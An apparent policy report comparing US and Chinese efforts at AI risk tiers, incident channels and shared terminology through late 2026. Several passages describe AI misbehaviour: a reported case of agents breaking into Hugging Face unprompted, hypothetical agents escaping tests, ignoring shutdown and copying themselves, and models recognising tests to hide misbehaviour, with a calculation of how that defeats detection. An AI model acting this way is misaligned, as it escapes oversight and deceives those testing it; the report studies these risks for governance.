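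Some Chinese scholars wanted their government to follow the EU. Huang and Wang (2024), in *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle*, wrote that China had the idea of grading AI but no detailed rules for it, and recommended a dedicated AI law with grades, matching duties and legal liability. The July 2026 draft has grades but no duties. Adding duties to its five levels would bring China's treatment of the hiring tool closer to the EU's, but the open-weight model would still have no grade. To cover that model, China would also need something like the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models.

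## What the two countries have agreed about AI risk

The American and Chinese governments have both endorsed several texts on AI risk since 2023. These texts name dangers and promise talks but don't set levels of risk, so they would not change the results for the hiring tool, the chatbot or the open-weight model. Scientists from the two countries have agreed on a more specific list of things AI should never do. Some developers in each country have also published thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

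### Declarations and UN resolutions

On November 1, 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They acknowledged the risks of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

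The declaration also suggests that governments could make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This is the closest that any text endorsed by both governments comes to *fenlei fenji*. But "classifications" and "categorisations" both refer to sorting by kind rather than by level, and each country would do its own sorting.

The two governments did not agree on testing. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments that included the United States and Britain but not China made plans with leading companies to test new models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and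 one that evades human oversight. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign this text, which came closest to setting common risk tiers for dangerous models.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. China drafted the July resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The resolutions are not binding and do not cover military AI.

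Neither the American nor the Chinese resolution grades AI systems by risk. The American resolution calls on countries not to use AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This resembles a prohibited tier, but the resolution doesn't list any such systems, so each government decides which of its own to stop using. The Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which Chinese officials can cite against American chip controls.

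In February 2025, China joined about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The statement had no risk tiers. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi.

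### The talks under President Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

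Biden and Xi were more specific when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny having agreed to it.

The statement doesn't need a grading scheme because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and requires only that a human make it. But it doesn't cover the information a leader would base that decision on. If an AI system misread satellite images as a missile attack and a president ordered a nuclear strike in response, the decision would meet the statement's requirement even though an AI error caused the launch.

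### From Busan to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a trade truce. Xi mentioned AI as a possible area for cooperation, but they reached no agreement on AI risk.

Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) argued that the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the promise of the new consultation channels. On July 21, Reuters reported that an AI dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026).

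Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on September 20, as The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

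Trade officials have taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in 2024. This may help keep the talks going, because both governments want to preserve the trade truce. But neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests AI models, so any technical agreement would need experts from other agencies, such as CAISI or the CAC. The change also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so either government could offer concessions on one in exchange for concessions on the other.

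Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two commitments on AI, which each government published in its own words.

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
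| Alerts | A communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents |
| Risk levels | None | None |

The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

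The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence" ("SI"). Xinhua's English-language list uses "AI" throughout, as does its English account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials accepted the new term. The difference could matter if a future agreement covered only "SI", because a Chinese reader might reasonably think that excludes today's chatbots.

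CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### What would trigger an alert?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

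The channel needs some kind of severity threshold, whether or not it is called a grade. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, but the company stopped it before any patient was harmed. This would be a control incident under the October federal guidance, but California's law probably wouldn't require a report. Without a shared threshold, a Chinese official would have to guess which standard the Americans meant, or might decide that the incident was too embarrassing to report.

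*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed three directions for the November AI talks between China and the United States. The first was to explore standards for classifying and grading AI risk. The two sides would discuss what counts as a "major risk" and what model behavior counts as serious loss of control. Next, they would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The commentary also called for full Chinese participation in AI discussions and for more countries to have a voice.

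This is the most direct proposal to use *fenlei fenji* between the two countries, but it was a commentator's suggestion, not an announced agenda. People involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account's author only that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November because time had been short in September. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the same author that the state could try cooperation first if Washington moved slowly.

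Gilad Abiri proposed a different topic in a November 24 article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Abiri wrote that since the two governments had already agreed to discuss risks, they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments could agree on tests without first agreeing on what to call each risk.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue were closer to Abiri's topic than to shared risk grades. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views, but it could happen without either government sharing its test results.

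### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua attributed this call to Xi alone and did not report Trump's answer.

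Bessent reported an agreement on military AI the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved

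These commitments differ. An AI-guided drone that chose and destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first version but probably not the other two. The word "major" sets a severity threshold, but nobody has published a definition of it. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who approves a list of 500 targets without reading it is involved but not in control.

So far, only the United States has described the Shenzhen agreement, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. If China confirmed it, the agreement would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. Both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain in February 2026.

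Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account describes any results from the AI dialogue planned for November. As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have published a threshold, procedure or contact list for the incident channel.

Other disputes continued around the time of the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. In the interview about military AI, Bessent also said American laboratories should keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

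| Text or meeting | Date | United States | China | Did it use tiers or grades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No; countries could classify risks themselves |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Drafted | Co-sponsored | No |
| Geneva talks | May 2024 | Took part | Took part | No joint text |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | No levels; a promise to work out thresholds |
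| UN resolution on AI capacity | July 2024 | Supported | Drafted | No |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | No |
| Busan meeting | October 2025 | Took part | Took part | No agreement on AI risk |
| Washington summit | September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No; "incidents" not defined |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | November 2026 | Announced | Not in Xinhua's account | "Major" operations, not defined |

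### Trump's position in autumn 2026

Any common grades would need President Trump's support, and his statements have been mixed. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later, he agreed with Xi on the incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In October, Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he then opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the APEC summit. According to Bloomberg, he also accepted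 there that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

These positions are compatible if Trump accepts agreements between leaders but rejects international regulation. In that case, he could support a hotline or a promise about military decisions, but not a shared risk scale used to decide which models American companies could release.

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, Trump made one proposal about catastrophic risk. He called for an AI system to verify that countries obey the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The proposal would use AI to reduce a biological danger without limiting AI itself. The next day, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China's list of outcomes from the Washington summit, published a year later, does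 not mention the verification system.

### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific than their governments. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in Britain in October 2023. Participants at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, signed a statement with five "red lines" for AI systems:

- **Copying or improving itself.** No system should be able to do this without explicit human approval and help.
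- **Seeking power.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Helping with weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

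The signatories included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work behind modern AI. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. They all signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't commit their governments or any company.

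A red line has only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. It is easier to agree on than a five-grade scale because nobody has to decide how a privacy leak compares with a delayed diagnosis. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" still need definitions. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without instructions, which fits most of the description in the red line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much damage counts as serious.

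Most of the lines concern a system's capabilities, which a developer can test before release. The line on seeking power concerns behavior, which a developer might see only after the system is in use. Deception makes all the tests less reliable, which is probably why the scientists gave it its own line.

The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. TC260 made a similar proposal six months later in the first version of its Governance Framework. There is no public evidence that the scientists' statement led to TC260's proposal, but some of the Chinese scientists involved advise their government.

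At later meetings, the scientists turned to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that developers whose models pass set thresholds should have to show with high confidence that the models are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. Neither statement grades AI into several levels.

### Developers' thresholds

Developers have come closest to common risk tiers. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its two thresholds are a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk.

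The lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and must control who uses the model. In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both. To place a model in a zone, assessors consider where it will run, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make that harm possible.

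The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs extra security or a safety review. The table compares the companies' 2025 thresholds with results from Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests of leading models.

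| Domain | Shanghai tests | OpenAI thresholds | Google DeepMind thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models may be in the yellow zone | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | Helps people with limited resources cause severe harm; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No model past the yellow line | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself | Helps with high-impact attacks that cause severe harm |
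| Manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | None | Systematically changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm |
| Automated AI research | No model past the yellow line | High: works like a skilled engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Greatly speeds up AI research, or fully automates it |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models in the yellow zone | None; under study | No separate threshold |
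| Deception | Some reasoning models in the yellow zone | None; under study | Exploratory levels |

The closest match is on biology. The Shanghai testers could not rule out that most models had passed their yellow line, and in the same month OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Both groups acted because they were uncertain, without waiting for proof. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore have made similar decisions about the same model, even if they used different names for its risk level.

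American companies disagree with each other about manipulation as much as they do with the Shanghai framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. The Shanghai framework also gives more attention than the American companies do to self-replication and deception, which two of the scientists' red lines cover.

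The July 2025 test results are too old to show what current models can do. The thresholds may also have changed, since companies revise these documents often. The tiers depend on each developer's own judgment, and no outside body checks whether "yellow" in Shanghai and "High" in San Francisco mean a similar level of danger.

### What Chinese companies have published

The Shanghai framework comes from a laboratory and a consultancy, and its thresholds don't bind Chinese companies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline. When the American evaluator METR reviewed published safety policies in December 2025, it found such policies at twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

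In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed broader safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments have no capability thresholds, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model in the Shanghai framework's red zone.

A Chinese company can also act on a danger without publishing a threshold for it. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

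Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse, which is stronger evidence of concern than signing a declaration. Removing the cyberattack material also suits open-weight models, because users can strip out a trained refusal more easily than they can add missing knowledge. Since Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, anyone with enough skill and computing power has been able to train the model on that material again.

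The score doesn't place the model in a risk tier. A hacking test measures the share of assigned tasks a model completes, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model can automate attacks on well-defended targets. To grade Kimi K3.1 Pro, an assessor would need to know how hard the tasks were and whether success on them carries over to real systems.

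## Whether shared risk terms help with catastrophic risk

Chinese and American texts describe some of the same catastrophic risks, but the two governments have no common threshold for any of them. Some analysts think the overlap on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is enough to build on. Others think the shared terms reflect different fears and interests, so agreeing on them achieves little. Still others would ignore the vocabulary and work on tests and incident reports.

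Experts at a single Chinese institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, disagree with each other, so opinion isn't split by country.

### Starting from the overlap

Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, thinks the overlap is real. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), the Chinese version of an article for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao wrote that the two countries were starting to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. Xiao's evidence is that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Zhipu, now talk publicly about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

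Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the argument in more detail in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, where Xiao's essay focuses on cyberattacks and biology. Neither country gains if AI lets a small group do biological work that once took a state laboratory. As AI systems become more autonomous, governments may also find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack.

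Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company breaks into an American power company without being told to. American officials could mistake this for a military operation. If both governments already recognized loss of control as a danger, Beijing could explain what had happened in terms the Americans would understand. But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, so the shared term would help only if the Americans could verify it.

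Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, proposes that the two countries go beyond naming dangers and promote ways of classifying, grading and assessing AI risks that more countries could accept. Sun thinks this could turn the two from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers", much as Corry's distinction between threat and risk would suggest.

Skeptics can answer that signing a list of common dangers requires no concessions. Sun's list includes both loss of control and hallucinations, and governments would still have to decide which matters more. In reply, Sun proposes building on what the leaders have already accepted. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear weapons, then discuss extending it to other strategic weapons.

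### Different fears under the same words

Dong Ting, another fellow at the center, used to wonder why even a threat to human survival didn't unite governments. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) concludes that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. American warnings about "frontier models" present Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits their experience as regulators. Chinese officials call AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Companies also compete this way when they emphasize the risks their own researchers are best at studying.

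Loss of control can also mean different things to people who fear it. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's concern as AI escaping human control, and therefore the Party's control. A Party official might consider a chatbot out of control if it kept criticizing the government despite every filter, while a developer in California might think it was working normally.

However, people can want the same safeguard for different reasons. A landlord who fears for a building and a tenant who fears for her life both want a smoke alarm. A Party official and an American engineer could also both want a reliable way to stop an AI agent. They would probably disagree about who should be able to use it, so an agreement could require a way to stop the agent and let each country decide who controls it.

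Dong still sees room for cooperation on research, emergency plans and practical safeguards, which are useful however people define the risks. But Dong considers a unified framework "neither achievable nor necessary" and prefers that countries try different rules and learn from each other's results. This would work well for hiring tools, because a bad rule in one country does limited damage and others can avoid it, but less well for engineered pandemics, where one country's failure could kill people everywhere before anyone learned from it.

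### Working without common terms

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what American and Chinese experts can discuss about advanced AI without leaking sensitive information. Track II talks are unofficial meetings, usually of scholars and former officials. The two main dangers the paper identifies are that participants might spread knowledge that helps others build more dangerous AI, or accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do. Explaining how to keep test conditions consistent carries little risk, but listing the biology questions a model answered too well might help someone make a weapon.

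The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also favors technical work over trying to settle wider political disputes, according to UDLAP's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues for direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. If the only line were between the two governments, they might learn of a problem in one of these models only after its developer had decided to report it.

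Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a narrow job for an official channel in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. It would not try to settle blame during a crisis. It would establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly was real, whether it was local or spreading, and whether someone had faked it. The first message would contain only:

- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender was about who or what caused it
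- any signs of deception
- what the sender had done to contain it

Dong suggests something similar for fake videos and other AI-generated content. The two governments would take a few hours to consult and verify before they responded politically. Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one message from Khrushchev had taken close to 12 hours to receive and decode. The hotline gave leaders time to avoid decisions they couldn't reverse, though it didn't resolve any basic Cold War dispute.

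These channels would still need some definition of an incident. Officials could avoid part of this problem by listing the events that require a call. For example, each side could promise to call whenever an AI agent from its territory entered a computer system in the other country without authorization. The two sides would not have to agree on whether the event counted as loss of control or how severe it was. But a list will miss some new kinds of accident, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

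### A glossary of nuclear terms

Governments have tried to share vocabulary about catastrophic risks before, including through a nuclear glossary that began with scientists. In 2008, the American National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. Such work can prevent misunderstandings. For example, the Chinese word *weishe* (威慑), the usual translation of "deterrence", can also include coercion, so an American who translated it as "deterrence" might miss a threat.

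The scientists' work led to an official project. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, known as the P5, are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. According to the foreword to the second edition of their glossary (P5, 2022), they set up a working group on nuclear terms in 2011, and China coordinated it from 2012 to 2015. The first edition came out in 2015.

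When the talks began, some people hoped they would produce more than definitions. Taipei Times' *China set to lead key talks on nuclear terms glossary* (2012) reported that they could eventually make China's nuclear arsenal and strategy clearer. Analysts considered China the most secretive of the five countries involved.

That clarity did not come. Countries can agree on what "warhead" means without disclosing how many they have, and China still doesn't publish the size of its arsenal. Outside researchers estimate that it grew from about 240 warheads in 2012 to at least 600 in 2025. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

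The glossary gave diplomats and translators a common reference in four languages. It also kept the five working together on one task while their relations worsened. China submitted the second edition to a treaty conference on behalf of all five, according to a working paper by the P5 (2021). For AI, the precedent suggests that China will work patiently on definitions and may even lead that work, but that the work can go on for a decade without producing any limits or disclosures.

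### The seven-level scale for nuclear events

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale goes further than a glossary because it grades events by severity. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. China and the United States both use the scale.

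The nuclear event scale can grade an event by harm to people and the environment, damage inside a facility, or the failure of safeguards. The last criterion lets countries grade near misses. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant was rated level 3 because it disabled safety systems, although it released no radioactive material. An AI scale with the same criterion could grade the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by the safeguards that failed, even though nobody was hurt.

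The scale has changed how governments tell each other and the public about accidents. The agency asks governments to report events at level 2 or higher within 24 hours. But countries use the scale voluntarily and grade their own events. Japan first put the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, raised it to 5 six days later, and took a month to raise it to 7, the same level as Chernobyl. The agency advises countries not to base their emergency response on the scale, so people near Fukushima did not have to wait for the final grade before they left.

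In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn that simple comparisons between AI and nuclear technology hide real differences in how the two work and cause harm. They also think a Cold War model of two rivals leaves out other countries and groups that matter.

Both warnings apply to an AI event scale. Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but an AI system that escapes from a laboratory may leave no trace that a neighboring country can measure. A scale used only by China and the United States would not cover an accident involving a downloaded model in a third country.

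### Two lists of AI terms

The Brookings Institution and CISS have held Track II talks on AI and national security since 2019. Participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions was "a limiting factor" in understanding each other, according to Brookings (2025). The two sides wrote separate, parallel sets of definitions, although China Daily described the result as a shared glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) says that none of the American definitions is official.

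The first lists came out in August 2024 and mainly covered military matters. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) starts by defining weapons. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The American experts count an event as catastrophic only if it permanently harms at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, 20 percent is 68 million, more than a million times California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An engineered virus that killed 10 million Americans would not meet the population test. Americans therefore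 don't share a definition of "catastrophic", and a Chinese negotiator would have to ask which one they meant.

The definitions of loss of control are closer. The American experts define it as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing had no established definition of loss of control for AI and proposes one. It counts a system as out of control if either the system fails to operate as people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The Chinese entry also includes the passage from version 2.0 of the Governance Framework about terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons.

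| Hypothetical event | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores a shutdown order and copies itself to other computers | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A delivery drone flies to the wrong house, and its operator calls it back | Not loss of control | Loss of control, if read literally |
| A chatbot explains a nerve agent to a terrorist who asks | Not loss of control | Loss of control over weapons knowledge |

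Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, also suggests borrowing two tests that lawyers use in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state finances, trains or equips the group and helps plan its operations. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. An army that trained an AI agent and planned its missions might have overall control of it, but not effective control when the agent attacked a target nobody had chosen. The tests could help two governments argue about responsibility after an accident, though courts developed them for groups of people.

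The glossaries have had little visible effect on official agreements. They came out three months before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, but no public evidence connects the two. In September 2026, the two governments set up their incident channel without defining "incident". So far, the glossaries have mainly helped experts see where they disagree. Someone who had read both entries would know to ask whether a Chinese proposal on "loss of control" included weapons knowledge.

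### Qi Haotian's theory of rivals and risk

A year before proposing the incident template, Qi argued in *超越二元论* (2025) that whether countries cooperate on AI depends on a risk's level and how identifiable it is. Qi measures level mainly by the severity of the consequences. Identifiability is how likely people are to find the particular risk.

Engineers can test for a data leak or a coding error, so these risks are fairly identifiable. Risks that build up slowly or come from interactions between complex systems are harder to identify. Qi expects identifiable risks to encourage cooperation because both sides can see the same problem. When they can't, they tend to suspect each other.

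| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | Joint prevention, even between rivals; example: AI and nuclear weapons | Active cooperation; example: smart factories |
| Hard to identify | Racing and confrontation; example: some military AI | Cautious separation; example: AI's energy use |

Joint prevention is a limited kind of cooperation. The two countries try to avoid a disaster but don't try to develop anything together.

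Loss of control can fall into more than one category of Qi's theory, depending on how easy it is to identify. If a model rewrites its shutdown script during a test, engineers in both countries can examine the log. The risk is severe and identifiable, so the theory predicts joint prevention. If models learn to recognize tests and behave well in them, the risk becomes harder to identify, and the theory predicts a race.

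Two governments looking at the same evidence of misbehavior could quickly lose it if a model starts to recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks. In 100 independent test tasks, testers have an 87 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the model recognizes 95 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of test tasks, and the testers' chance of seeing any misbehavior falls to about 10 percent.

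On this theory, the best way to improve cooperation is to improve testing. Shared terms would help mainly by letting testers in both countries record their findings in the same way.

Qi chose typical cases to illustrate each box of the theory, so they don't show whether it can predict new ones. The theory also doesn't separate what a developer can identify from what a foreign government can. An American laboratory might know exactly what is wrong with its model while the Chinese government knows nothing. Even Qi's example of nuclear weapons is less clear than it looks. In the 2026 collection, Qi writes that AI enters strategic systems at many points, so managing it isn't just a matter of who controls the button. Outsiders would struggle to identify all those points.

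Qi also writes that when countries disagree about how high an identifiable risk is, the one that sees less risk tends to seek cooperation, while the other takes precautions. This fits data protection, where the EU's top court struck down a data transfer arrangement with the United States in 2020. It fits loss of control less well, since Xi has sounded more worried about it than Trump, yet in Shenzhen it was Xi who asked for more coordination. A country can't protect itself from someone else's escaped AI by taking precautions only at home, so the more worried government has a reason to seek cooperation.

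### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

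The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners. Its editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human extinction if Party leaders considered the idea absurd. The essay also followed Xi's remarks on loss of control in July and version 3.0 of the Governance Framework in September. Because the three texts appeared within five months and were meant for different readers, together they are better evidence of what Party leaders think than any one of them alone.

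But an essay in *Qiushi* is not a policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. The translation "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the original, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is spreading and improving fast. The essay's publication just before a summit may also have been deliberate.

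Chinese companies don't seem to be acting on the warning. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". An intelligence explosion would begin with AI that improves itself, so these companies are pursuing the ability the essay presents as a possible danger. American laboratories are pursuing it too, although they often warn about it.

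The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese officials use "loss of control" only as a term for censorship. It doesn't show that they would give up anything to prevent a loss of control. A rule that delayed a Chinese model, or an offer to let foreigners examine one, would be much stronger evidence.

### Thresholds, consequences and checks

The dispute over shared terms is partly about whether the two countries could match their thresholds. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a scale on which a 1 percent chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5 percent chance is not. Two governments could both accept this scale and still disagree about a model with a 3 percent chance. They might also estimate different probabilities for the same model.

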